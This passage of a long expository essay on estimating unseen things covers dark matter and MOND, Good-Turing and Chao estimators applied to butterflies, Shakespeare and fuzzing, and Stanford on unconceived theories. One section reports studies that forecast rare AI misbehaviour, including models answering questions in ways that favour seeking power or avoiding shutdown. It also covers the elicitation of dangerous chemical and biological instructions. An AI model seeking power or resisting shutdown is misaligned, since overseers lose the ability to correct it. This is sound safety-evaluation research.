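Sinclair-Desgagné proves that any newly discovered link between listed objects and listed attributes must lie within one of these groups. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since a new link can appear only where the table had none, though he finds it somewhat surprising. The grouping may still help, for instance by prompting the company to consider hacking and strikes together. But the method does not rank the blanks, and most blanks in a real table will be there because the object lacks the attribute.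 Large tables can also contain an enormous number of groups. He leaves open whether the search would be useful in practice.

The discovery in his example also adds two new objects and a new attribute, which one of the original objects turns out to have. For the electricity company, the attribute might be "uses up all the spare transformers", and a severe storm might have it. The company could check every blank cell without thinking of this, because the table has no column for it. The method cannot predict which new objects will appear either. Similarly, Mendeleev could not have predicted argon from the gaps in his table, because its columns sorted elements by how they combined with others and he had no column for elements that did not combine at all.

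## Dark matter: an unseen substance or a wrong law of gravity

Nobody has isolated dark matter, as chemists eventually did germanium, argon and helium, but most astronomers think it makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. They infer it from gravity, because galaxies, clusters of galaxies and the early universe contain too little visible matter to explain what they measure. A minority think that the law of gravity is wrong. Each side can cite a precedent, since an unseen planet explained the errors in predictions of Uranus's orbit, while a new theory of gravity explained those for Mercury.

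### Three places with too much gravity

In 1933 the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky studied the Coma cluster, a group of galaxies held together by gravity. He estimated from its light that it contained about 800 galaxies, each with the mass of a billion Suns. That much mass could hold galaxies moving at about 80 kilometres a second, but their speeds along the line of sight varied by 1,000 or more. The mass needed grows with the square of the speed, so Zwicky concluded the cluster must be at least 400 times denser than its visible matter suggested.

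Zwicky overstated the discrepancy about eightfold because he thought the cluster was far closer than it is. X-ray telescopes later found hot gas between the galaxies in clusters, with several times the mass of the stars. Some of his missing matter was therefore ordinary matter that nobody could yet see. But in large clusters the gas and stars together supply only about a seventh of the mass required.

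The second anomaly is in how galaxies rotate. Gas on a circular orbit of radius *r* at speed *v* has an inward acceleration of v²/r. Newton's law gives GM/r², where *M* is the mass inside the orbit. Setting them equal gives

M = v²r / G

This is exact for a spherical mass and close enough for a disc. Far beyond most of a galaxy's light, *M* should hardly grow with distance, so speeds should fall, as they do for the planets. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) recounts that Vera Rubin and others instead found roughly constant speeds, and that these flat rotation curves made a strong case for dark matter.

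The spiral galaxy NGC 3198 is a standard example. In 1985 Tjeerd van Albada and colleagues published a rotation curve for its hydrogen gas that extended far beyond the bright disc.

| NGC 3198, out to 98,000 light years | |
|---|---|
| Measured speed | 150 km/s |
| Mass needed, from v²r/G | 157 billion Suns |
| Stars (at most) and gas | 36 billion Suns |
| Speed that the stars and gas alone would produce | 72 km/s |

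More than three quarters of the mass is missing.

The third anomaly is in the cosmic microwave background, light released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Its temperature varies across the sky by about one part in 100,000. Before the light was released, gravity pulled hot gas into denser regions and the pressure of trapped light pushed it out again, producing sound waves. A graph of the strength of the temperature variations against their size on the sky has a series of peaks. With ordinary matter alone, the gravity driving the waves would have faded as they oscillated, and each peak should be weaker than the one before. The Planck satellite found that the third peak was almost as strong as the second. This is expected if most of the matter was affected by gravity but not by the pressure of light. The best fit to the data has about 5.4 times as much dark matter as ordinary matter.

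### Two repairs

One repair keeps the law of gravity and adds mass:

v²/r = G(M_visible + M_dark) / r²

For a flat rotation curve, the total mass within radius *r* must grow in proportion to *r*. The unseen matter then forms a halo around the galaxy, and the halo's density falls as 1/r². This matter must neither emit nor absorb light, and it must have moved slowly enough in the early universe to clump. Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hunting dark matter* that no known particle has the right properties.

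The other repair, which the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983, is Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND. It adds no mass and changes the relation between force and acceleration:

μ(a/a₀) × a = GM_visible / r²

Here *a* is the actual acceleration and a₀ is a new constant of nature, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, or 80 billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) gives the two limits that define μ. When *a* is much larger than a₀, μ is 1 and Newton's law holds. When *a* is much smaller, μ equals a/a₀. The left side then becomes a²/a₀, and substituting v²/r for *a* gives

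v⁴ = GM_visible a₀

The radius has cancelled out, so the rotation curve is flat. At the edge of NGC 3198, the acceleration is about a fifth of a₀, and the visible matter has the mass of 36 billion Suns. This gives a predicted speed of 155 kilometres a second, and the measured speed is 150. The match is closer than we should expect, because the galaxy's distance and the mass of its stars are both uncertain. But halving the visible mass would lower the predicted speed by only 16 per cent.

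In MOND, visible matter alone determines how an isolated galaxy rotates. If dark matter exists, two galaxies that look the same could have different haloes and rotate differently, so supporters of dark matter have to explain why this rarely happens. Dark matter can also be where visible matter is not, so MOND's supporters have to explain any case where the two seem to have separated.

### The best evidence for MOND

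In 2016 Stacy McGaugh, Federico Lelli and James Schombert compared the actual acceleration at about 2,700 points in 153 galaxies with the acceleration that Newton's law predicts from the visible matter. The points lie along a single curve, with little more scatter than measurement error would produce, and the curve departs from Newton's law near a₀. Anyone who knows where a galaxy's stars and gas are can therefore predict its rotation fairly well without including dark matter in the calculation.

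By Scerri and Worrall's standard, the tight relation supports MOND because Milgrom predicted it in 1983, including for faint, diffuse galaxies whose rotation astronomers measured well only later. Flat rotation curves do not support it, because he designed his formula to produce them.

*Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* argues that standard cosmology can account for the fixed acceleration too. In simulations with dark matter, heavier haloes form heavier galaxies in a fairly regular way, which ties rotation to visible mass. This answer is reasonable, but it supports dark matter less strongly than Milgrom's prediction supports his theory, because researchers adjusted how stars form and explode in many of these simulations to get realistic galaxies.

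### The best evidence for dark matter

If gravity comes only from visible matter, it should be strongest where most of the visible matter is. *Merging Galaxy Clusters and the Search for New Physics of Dark Matter* (2026) explains why colliding clusters test this. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other. Their galaxies were too far apart to collide, but their gas clouds, which contain most of the visible matter, ran into each other and slowed down. Astronomers mapped the mass by measuring how its gravity bends light from more distant galaxies, and found that most of it is with the clusters' galaxies, not the gas. Dark matter that rarely collides with anything would have kept moving with the galaxies.

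MOND's supporters reply that the theory already needed unseen matter in clusters, because even under its law the visible matter there falls short by roughly a factor of two. They have suggested neutrinos or undetected ordinary matter, either of which could have passed through the collision along with the galaxies. This answers the objection, but MOND then needs both a new law and an unseen substance. Laboratory measurements have also shown that ordinary neutrinos are too light to fill the gap.

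The microwave background is a harder problem. Milgrom's formula describes slow motion in weak gravity, but the expanding early universe requires a relativistic theory. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* says that nobody has built a version of MOND that matches the standard theory's successes there. This overlooks the partial success of a relativistic version that Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published in 2021. It reproduces the peaks, but it uses an extra field that behaved much like dark matter in the early universe, which makes the difference between the two repairs less clear.

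### Why agreement between anomalies counts

Suppose that H is the hypothesis that dark matter exists and H′ is the hypothesis that Newton's law fails in galaxies. If two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂ are independent under each hypothesis, then

odds after both = prior odds × [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | H′)] × [P(E₂ | H) / P(E₂ | H′)]

Two flat rotation curves are not really independent evidence, because if the law of gravity fails in one galaxy, it will fail in the next. Once astronomers have seen the first curve, both dark matter and a wrong law of gravity lead them to expect the second, so it hardly changes the odds between the two hypotheses. Thousands of further curves can rule out mistakes about a particular galaxy, but not a mistake about gravity. Le Verrier's and Adams's agreement about Neptune's orbit was weak evidence for the same reason.

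Clusters suggest that ordinary matter is about 14 per cent of all matter. If dark matter exists, the microwave background should give a similar share, and it gives 16 per cent. There would be no reason to expect this match if the law of gravity merely fails in galaxies. For illustration, suppose that under H′ the microwave background was equally likely to suggest any share from 1 to 100 per cent. The chance of a figure between 12 and 18 per cent would then be about one in sixteen, so a match would multiply the odds in favour of dark matter by up to sixteen.

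Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, provides a further check. Nuclear reactions made it in the first minutes after the Big Bang, and the amount that survived depended on the density of ordinary matter. Measurements of deuterium in distant gas clouds give nearly the same density as the microwave background does. Kahlhoefer and colleagues cite this as one reason to think that dark matter cannot consist only of ordinary matter.

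Rotation curves agree with these figures less precisely. They measure only the mass inside the outermost gas, and a halo can extend much further, so the curve for NGC 3198 gives a minimum for the galaxy's total mass. All the evidence for dark matter comes from its gravity. Agreement between the methods makes a set of unrelated mistakes very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a single fundamental mistake about gravity that affects them all.

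### Looking for the particle

Detecting a dark matter particle would provide evidence that does not depend on gravity. Many physicists expected dark matter to consist of weakly interacting massive particles, or WIMPs, which would occasionally strike atomic nuclei. The LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) experiment looks for these collisions in 10 tonnes of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. A struck nucleus recoils and produces a flash of light and free electrons.

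The expected number of collisions per kilogram of xenon is proportional to

ρvσ / m

where ρ is the density of dark matter near the Earth, *v* its speed, *m* the mass of one particle, and σ the cross section, which measures how readily a particle hits a nucleus. Stellar motions put ρ at roughly one proton's mass in every two or three cubic centimetres. If no collisions occur, σ must be small. For a particle about 40 times as heavy as a proton, LZ has shown that the cross section for hitting a single proton or neutron is below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres, under the usual assumptions about the halo. Kahlhoefer and colleagues report limits about eight times weaker from two other xenon detectors, XENONnT in Italy and PandaX-4T in China.

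No experiment has conclusively detected dark matter. The Italian experiment DAMA/LIBRA has recorded a yearly rise and fall in its signal for more than two decades, which could be caused by the Earth moving through a halo of dark matter particles. But under most common assumptions, more sensitive detectors should have seen the same particles, and they have not.

In September 2026 LZ reported one collision, recorded on 16 June 2023, that its researchers could not easily explain. The nucleus recoiled with 248 thousand electronvolts of energy, in a range where they had expected only about 0.01 background events. *A closer look at the LZ 248 keV event* (2026) gives the event's significance as 2.6 sigma, after allowing for the many places where a surprise could have turned up. Known backgrounds would produce something this unusual in about one search in 200. Fernandez (2026), in *LZ sees surprising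 result in search for dark matter*, less exactly describes this as about a 0.5 per cent chance that known backgrounds could explain the event. That does not make dark matter 99.5 per cent likely, as telescoper (2026) warned in *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* on the day of the announcement. LZ's spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell, told SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter."

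The failed searches count against WIMPs but much less against dark matter in general. They limit σ, which measures how strongly the particles interact with ordinary matter, while the evidence from galaxies concerns ρ, the density of dark matter. These detectors would miss a particle that interacts only through gravity. They would also miss black holes left over from the early universe, which Kahlhoefer and colleagues still consider possible.

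### Testing gravity where dark matter cannot help

Two stars that orbit each other at a great distance form a wide binary. According to *Distributions of wide binary stars in theory and in Gaia data* (2025), gravity between two stars with a combined mass of one Sun falls to a₀ at a separation of about 7,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. *Probing the nature of gravity in the low-acceleration limit* (2025) calculates that any dark matter inside such an orbit has less than a ten-thousandth of the stars' mass. That is far too little to affect their speeds, so a dark matter halo can't be the explanation if the stars do move too fast.

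According to *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026), MOND predicts that stars in wide binaries orbit up to 18 per cent faster than under Newton's law, after allowing for the Milky Way's own pull, which weakens the effect in MOND. Astronomers have tested this prediction and reached opposite conclusions from the same catalogue, compiled from observations by the European satellite Gaia. In 2023 Kyu-Hyun Chae reported gravity 1.43 times as strong as Newton's. In 2024 Indranil Banik and colleagues favoured Newton at 19 sigma.

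The disagreement continued through 2026. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) removed pairs with poor measurements and found Newton's law up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) examined those critics' arguments about data quality and still found the anomaly. A major difficulty is that an undetected third star close to one of the pair can make the pair seem to move too fast. Here Newton's defenders appeal to unseen objects, although astronomers can look for a third star by measuring velocities repeatedly.

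Measurements of motion in all three dimensions have given conflicting results. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026) found an anomaly in 36 carefully chosen pairs of stars, equivalent to speeds about 26 per cent too high for Newtonian gravity. Saad and Ting analysed the same pairs and got a result consistent with Newtonian gravity. In *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, Chae, Park and Yoon (2026) blame that result on a fatal error in the code or on arbitrarily enlarged measurement errors.

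Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues (2026), in *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems*, found Newtonian orbits for 64 of 69 pairs of stars, with speeds between 0.93 and 1.03 times the Newtonian value. This is evidence against MOND, but their low-acceleration group includes pairs with accelerations up to eight times a₀, where MOND's effect would be smaller than 18 per cent.

The five pairs without a Newtonian orbit show where the two sides differ. Chae and colleagues treat one of them, the stars HD 189739 and HD 189760, as a bound pair that Newton's law cannot hold together. Pasquini and colleagues treat the two stars as a former pair that is probably no longer bound, in which case their relative speed is not evidence about the strength of gravity. Including unbound pairs would create a false anomaly, but astronomers need a reason to exclude a pair other than that Newton's law cannot bind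 it, because excluding pairs on that ground alone would hide a real anomaly. They have such a reason for one of the five, whose stars belong to a young group whose members are drifting apart.

Gaia's fourth catalogue, released on 2 December 2026, should help. It draws on 66 months of observations, according to *Gaia DR4* (2026) from CNRS, the French national research organisation. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* had already fixed a protocol for analysing the catalogue, so that nobody following the protocol can choose the rules for excluding pairs after seeing the results they give.

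### A hidden entity that can fit anything

Rotation curves alone can hardly refute dark matter. Given almost any measured curve, an astronomer can calculate the mass needed at each radius, subtract the visible mass and attribute the rest to a dark matter halo. This fails only if the halo would need negative mass somewhere, so a halo could fit the curve even if the assumed law of gravity were wrong.

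LZ's single event quickly drew many explanations. *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) cites about a dozen papers on it from September 2026 alone. These papers propose particles that absorb energy on impact, particles that release it, particles sped up by cosmic rays, and neutrons that disappear. *Endothermic dark matter with a light dark photon* (2026) compared models with distinct recoil patterns and found that the single measured energy favoured the best model over the worst by odds of only about 1.1 to 1.

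Astronomers can limit this freedom by checking the same halo against several kinds of evidence. A halo fitted to a galaxy's rotation must also bend light by the observed amount. The total quantity of dark matter must match the microwave background, and simulations of how matter clumps allow only certain halo shapes. Adjusting a halo to meet one of these constraints can make it violate another. MOND needs similar checks, since its supporters can choose the exact form of μ, add unseen matter in clusters and add fields in the early universe.

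An explanation can also fail by its own standards. *A closer look at the LZ 248 keV event* calculated how strongly one kind of fast-moving particle would have to interact to cause the collision. The required strength was outside the range where the theory used for the calculation is valid.

Other explanations predict events that LZ has not yet reported. *A Comprehensive Interpretation of the LZ High-Energy Recoil Event* (2026) cites a calculation for one proposed particle, a type of Higgsino. If this particle caused the event, three to ten more collisions should have occurred at higher energies, roughly 350 to 590 thousand electronvolts. LZ has not published how well it would have detected collisions in that range, so their absence would not yet rule the particle out. The collaboration is analysing a data set about twice as large as the one that contained the event.

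## Unseen species: estimating how much has not yet been observed

Naturalists can estimate how many species they have missed from the counts of what they have caught. Similarly, astronomers can estimate how much dark matter a galaxy contains without knowing what dark matter is.

The British naturalist Steven Corbet collected butterflies of 620 species in Malaya. Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, report that he had only one specimen each for 118 of these species. If he had found nearly every species there, he should have caught most of them several times. The many single specimens suggested that he had missed other rare species.

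Ronald Fisher, a statistician, assumed that Corbet caught each species at random at its own rate, and that these rates varied enormously. He concluded that the number of species with *n* specimens should be about

αxⁿ / n

where α measures how rich in species the area is, and *x* is slightly less than 1. For Malaya, α was about 135.

| Specimens of a species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
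| Species with that many | 118 | 74 | 44 | 24 | 29 | 22 |
| Fisher's formula | 135 | 67 | 45 | 33 | 27 | 22 |

Under this formula, a sample of N specimens should contain α ln(1 + N/α) species, so each doubling of a large sample adds about 0.69α species. C. B. Williams's four years of records from a moth trap in Hertfordshire allow a rough check. The trap caught an average of 3,902 moths of 176 species a year. From these figures, the formula gives 228 species for all four years, and the trap caught 240.

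The formula cannot give the total number of species, because its predicted count rises without limit as the collection grows. Fisher knew that the real total was finite and wrote that a collection by itself gives no indication of how many species are missing from it. But a collection does provide good evidence about the chance that the next specimen will belong to a new species.

### The chance that the next one is new

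An obvious way to estimate how common a species is would be to use its share of the sample. Gale and Sampson point out the drawback, which is that every species missing from the sample gets a frequency of zero. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), a better method came out of I. J. Good's work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

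f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the size of the sample.

To see why this works, suppose a collector has caught *n* butterflies in no particular order, and f₁ of them are the only specimens of their species. The last butterfly she caught is as likely as any other to be one of these, so the chance that its species was new to her was about f₁/n. One more butterfly hardly changes this chance, so it is also about f₁/n for the next one she catches.

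R Documentation's *corbet* lists 9,031 specimens in Corbet's whole collection, which gives an estimated chance of 118/9,031, or 1.3 per cent, that the next butterfly would be a new species. This is too high for the next butterfly he would have met in the forest, because he stopped collecting every butterfly of a species once he had 24 and so had seen more common butterflies than he collected.

The estimate is reliable when the sample really is random. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested it on two simulated populations of known composition, and it stayed close to the true value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) draws on a proof that the error is unlikely to exceed a small multiple of 1/√n, however common or rare each kind is.

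### Shakespeare's unused words

Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, applied the same reasoning to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 884,647 words and 31,534 different words, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. Of these different words, 14,376 appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6 per cent, so about one word in 60 at the start of a newly discovered work should be one that does not appear in his known works.

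If that rate held steady, another 884,647 words of Shakespeare would contain 14,376 new ones. But the rate would fall as he used up the words he had not yet written. Good and George Toulmin had found a correction for this in 1956. For a new sample *t* times as large as the old one, the expected number of new kinds is

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. With *t* equal to 1, Efron and Thisted got 11,430 new words, with a standard error of 178. Fisher's approach gave 11,483. The same sum for Corbet's butterflies comes to 75 new species with a standard error of about 25, compared with 94 from Fisher's formula.

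When *t* is greater than 1, its powers grow so fast that the sum becomes unstable. Efron and Thisted instead calculated the smallest and largest numbers of new words compatible with the counts, allowing for some random error.

| Size of the new sample, compared with the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 times | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 10 times | 34,640 | 86,600 |
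| 20 times | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

They concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that he never used, but they could not give an upper limit. A version of Fisher's formula fitted the counts almost perfectly, but they knew it must ultimately fail because it implied an infinite vocabulary.

### A newly found poem

In November 1985 the Sunday Times printed a poem beginning "Shall I die?" and asked whether Shakespeare wrote it (Vickers, 2009, *Prologue. Gary Taylor finds a poem*). Taylor, an American scholar, had found the poem in a manuscript and believed it was Shakespeare's. It was only 429 words long, so Thisted and Efron could predict the number of new words from the first term of the sum alone. If Shakespeare wrote it, it should contain 14,376 × 429/884,647, or 6.97, words that appear nowhere else in his works. It contained nine, including "scanty"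 (Time, *Shall I Die?*).

This agreement is weak evidence, because other poets' work could pass the same test. *Shakespear's New Poem* (2021) reproduces Thisted and Efron's results for several other poems. After an adjustment for how many rare words each poem used, a poem by Christopher Marlowe had 10 new words, close to the 10.1 the method predicted for Shakespeare. One of Shakespeare's own poems had 14, although the method predicted 7.9.

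Thisted and Efron put more trust in a test of whether the gap between observed and expected counts changed steadily as words became rarer. A slope of zero meant a perfect match with Shakespeare. The new poem's slope was −0.075, with a standard error of 0.09, which they judged consistent with his authorship. But the test gave nearly the same slope for a poem by John Donne (−0.138) as for one of Shakespeare's own (−0.127).

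Valenza (1991), in *Are the Thisted-Efron authorship tests valid?*, later found that the tests gave consistent results among Shakespeare's plays but not between his plays and his poems. This is a serious problem when using the tests to judge a poem against a body of work that is mostly plays. The scholar Donald Foster also disputed Taylor's claim on stylistic grounds, according to Times Higher Education's *Love's labours found?*.

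### Why the total is harder to estimate

Efron and Thisted use an example to explain why there is no upper limit. Suppose Shakespeare knew another million words, each so rare that he would use it on average once in a million bodies of work the size of his own. Only about one of them should appear in everything he wrote. The word counts would be almost the same whether or not he knew these words, so they cannot rule out that he did.

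Yet the million words would hardly affect the chance that his next word was new, because together they would make up about one in every 884,647 words he wrote. Very rare kinds can make the total number of kinds much larger while adding almost nothing to the chance of meeting a new one.

A sample can still provide a minimum. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao showed that the number of unseen kinds is, on average, at least about

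f₁² / (2f₂)

If a naturalist catches 100 moths, including eight species seen once and four seen twice, there are probably at least 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 more species present. If only two species had been seen twice, the minimum would be 16. Many single specimens and few pairs are a sign that the species still being found are very rare, which means that many others could easily have been missed.

The formula comes from assuming that all species are equally common. If the sample is expected to contain λ specimens of each species, the expected numbers of species seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of unseen species is then estimated by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. If some species are rarer than others, the rarest are over-represented among the unseen, and the formula underestimates the number of unseen species.

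For Shakespeare, Chao's formula gives about 23,800 unused words. Efron and Thisted's minimum is higher because they also used the numbers of words that appeared three to nine times.

### Software testing

Programmers often look for security flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. If nothing crashes, they need to know how reassuring that is. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input as a specimen, whose species is defined by the path it takes through the program's code and whether it causes a crash.

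In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths and no crashes. Of those paths, 447 had appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447/63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. An input that caused a crash would also count as a new species, so the estimated chance of a crash was no higher. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen below one in a million.

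Böhme also used Chao's formula to estimate how many paths remained. At 12 hours, 70 paths had occurred twice, which gave 447²/140, or about 1,430 undiscovered paths. But AFL found only 448 more in the rest of the week, and by then the estimate of the total had dropped to 5,408, which left 16 to find. The 12-hour estimate, which was supposed to be a minimum, had been about three times too high. This is probably because AFL adapts its search to what it has already found, so its inputs are not independent.

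The same adaptation made a forecast of AFL's code coverage too low. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. It was forecast to reach 71.7 per cent five minutes later, but it reached 83.3 per cent. Most later forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual figure.

### Failures that AI testing has not yet produced

AI developers have a similar problem, because they test a system on far fewer cases than it will meet in use. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose measuring the share of real use that falls into situations with too few examples in the data. They define

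B(τ) = total probability of all situations seen fewer than τ times

When τ is 1, this is the chance of meeting a situation that is not in the data, and f₁/n estimates it. In a test case using wearable motion sensors, about 95 per cent of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. Records of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by diagnosis, gave the same figure.

The 95 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as a separate situation. One of the sensor data sets had 14 activities, which became 44 situations when divided by the tilt of the sensor and 78 when also divided by the intensity of movement. The 95 per cent came from a still finer division. A fine enough division would push the figure towards 100 per cent for almost any data, so the match between sensors and hospitals is weaker evidence that the method works generally than Pal and colleagues suggest. They also calculated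 the figure from raw frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero. Their result therefore shows how thinly the data cover known situations, not how many situations are missing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a particular harmful behaviour that has not appeared in a small test. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a query that usually gets a refusal has some small probability *p* of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues measured *p* for each test query and converted it to a score,

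ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with *p*. They then looked at how the highest scores increased with the number of queries. Under fairly general conditions, the score that only one query in *n* exceeds should lie close to a straight line when plotted against log *n*. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the true value in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler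 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 0.05. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 0.14.

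These forecasts can cover events far too rare to appear in a test, but somebody has to name the behaviour first. The Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, covers kinds of failure that nobody has named, provided that testers would recognise a new kind when they saw one, but it cannot give a separate estimate for each unseen kind.

### How the assumptions fail

All of these estimates assume that future observations will resemble past ones. Efron and Thisted warn that their predictions would not hold if newly discovered works of Shakespeare turned out to be business letters. Fisher and colleagues note that in temperate climates, a sample of insects from one season usually does not represent another. People can also change how they use an AI system. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers adapt their queries to a model, or when users find new uses for it.

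The estimates also depend on correctly recognising when something is new. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to what language models produce but counts some paraphrases as separate items, which inflates the number of items seen once and makes the estimate too high. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for finding blind spots. If a naturalist cannot tell two species apart, she will record the second as another specimen of the first, and the estimate will be too low. Williams left one genus of moths out of his analysis because its species were hard to identify.

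Finally, the sampling method must be able to reach everything of interest. Corbet noted that collections of tropical butterflies usually contain few of the species that fly at dusk. A fuzzer has the same limitation, and Böhme says that his estimates apply only to inputs that AFL can generate from the files it starts with. If a species never enters the trap, the estimated chance of finding something new will keep falling towards zero as trapping continues, even though that species is still missing.

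Even when all the assumptions hold, the formulas estimate only how much remains unseen, not what it is like. They use the number of species seen once, twice and so on, but not which species they were. Corbet could not use the 118 species he had caught only once to predict what the next new butterfly would look like, whereas Mendeleev could predict germanium's density from its neighbours in the periodic table. Nor can scientists use such counts to estimate how many theories they have not thought of, because they do not draw theories at random from a fixed population.

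## Theories nobody had thought of: Darwin on heredity and the limits of probability

In 1868 Charles Darwin published a theory of heredity that fitted the facts as he understood them, leaving no unexplained observations and no gap in a pattern. The theory was wrong, and he seems never to have considered the kind of theory that replaced it.

Darwin called his theory pangenesis. He supposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules. These circulate through the body, multiply by dividing, and gather in the reproductive organs. They pass to the offspring in a dormant state, and some later become active and direct its growth.

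Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not* lists what Darwin's gemmule hypothesis explained. Under the hypothesis, children resemble their parents because they receive their parents' gemmules. A parent who builds up a muscle can pass on the change, as Darwin believed, because the altered cells throw off altered gemmules. Some animals regrow a lost limb because gemmules are drawn to the wound. A grandparent's trait can reappear because gemmules can stay dormant for a generation.

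In this theory the parent's body produces the child's. Kyle Stanford's *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006) uses the case to show how a scientist can miss a serious alternative, here that parent and child resemble each other through a common cause. Two copies of a newspaper look alike because they came off the same press, not because one is a copy of the other. Parent and child might likewise both grow from hereditary material that passes down the family without the body altering it. Modern genetics is a theory of this kind.

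Darwin's cousin Francis Galton came close to it. He had tried to test pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits, and when the experiments failed, he gave up the idea that gemmules travel in the blood. In 1875 he sent Darwin an essay proposing that a fertilised egg contains a store of hereditary particles, which he called the stirp. Some of these particles develop into the body and have little or no influence on the next generation. The rest stay dormant and pass to the offspring unchanged.

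Darwin wrote to Francis Galton on 7 November 1875 that he could not fully grasp where they differed. He asked where Galton's theory placed all the gemmules in the sperm a male produces over a lifetime. Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* includes a later letter in which Darwin still could not define Galton's "developed", "sterile" and "fertile" germs.

These letters are weaker evidence than they appear. Galton had left many of his terms undefined, and Darwin reported that a clear-headed relative was just as puzzled. Darwin also had a real objection, because he was sure he had good cases of parents passing on the effects of injuries, which a pure common-cause theory could not explain. By 1875 he may have understood enough of Galton's idea to reject it. The evidence that Darwin had missed the alternative is better for 1868, and Novick and Scholl agree that he had, though they dispute Stanford's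 conclusion.

### Stanford's argument

Stanford thinks Darwin's mistake is typical of science. His argument has four premises:

1. Scientists often support a theory by elimination. They list the explanations they can think of and accept the best one.
2. Elimination is reliable only if the list includes every serious competitor.
3. Past scientists repeatedly left out competitors that their own evidence supported about equally well, and later scientists accepted some of those competitors.
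4. Today's scientists have the same mental limits and still rely on elimination, especially for things remote from human senses, such as the very small or the very distant past.

Stanford concludes that our best theories of such things probably have serious rivals that nobody has conceived, so we should not accept those theories as true. An older argument held that current theories will probably fail because successful past theories did, and its critics could answer that current theories are more successful. That answer does not work against Stanford, because his premises concern theorists, and nobody has shown that theorists have become more imaginative.

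Several philosophers, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Finnur Dellsén, reply that scientific communities have changed even if individuals have not. Many people working on a problem should miss fewer alternatives than one person. Galton's essay supports this, since it appeared only seven years after Darwin's theory. But a larger community helps only if its members think differently from one another, and shared training or cautious funding committees could lead thousands of scientists to overlook the same alternatives.

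Novick and Scholl agree that elimination is unreliable, but they question the first premise, arguing that biologists avoid accepting theories by elimination where they can. Darwin was privately confident in pangenesis, but other biologists never accepted it. The critic George Henry Lewes admired how much it explained but objected that nobody had shown gemmules to exist. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in it, beginning with the gemmules. Both wanted evidence for the cause that did not depend on how well it explained heredity. Twentieth-century geneticists supplied such evidence for a different cause by tracing hereditary differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

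This standard protects scientists who have failed to think of some rival theories. Once astronomers had seen Neptune, they did not have to think of every rival to Le Verrier's planet. But the standard is hard to meet, and in the most remote fields scientists may have only explanatory success to rely on. Novick and Scholl use the standard to defend only biology.

Stanford's argument also shows little about any particular theory. A field's poor track record can at most help to detect a gap in a theory, not to locate it. If historians found that six in ten past theories in a field had serious unconceived rivals, that would be a reason to start out doubtful about a new theory there. But it would not show whether the new theory had such a rival, or which part of it a rival would change, and strong direct evidence could outweigh the doubt. Stanford does allow that the risk depends on how remote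 the subject is, so a theory about amoebas is safer than one about quarks. This does not locate the gap either.

### Reserving belief for the unknown

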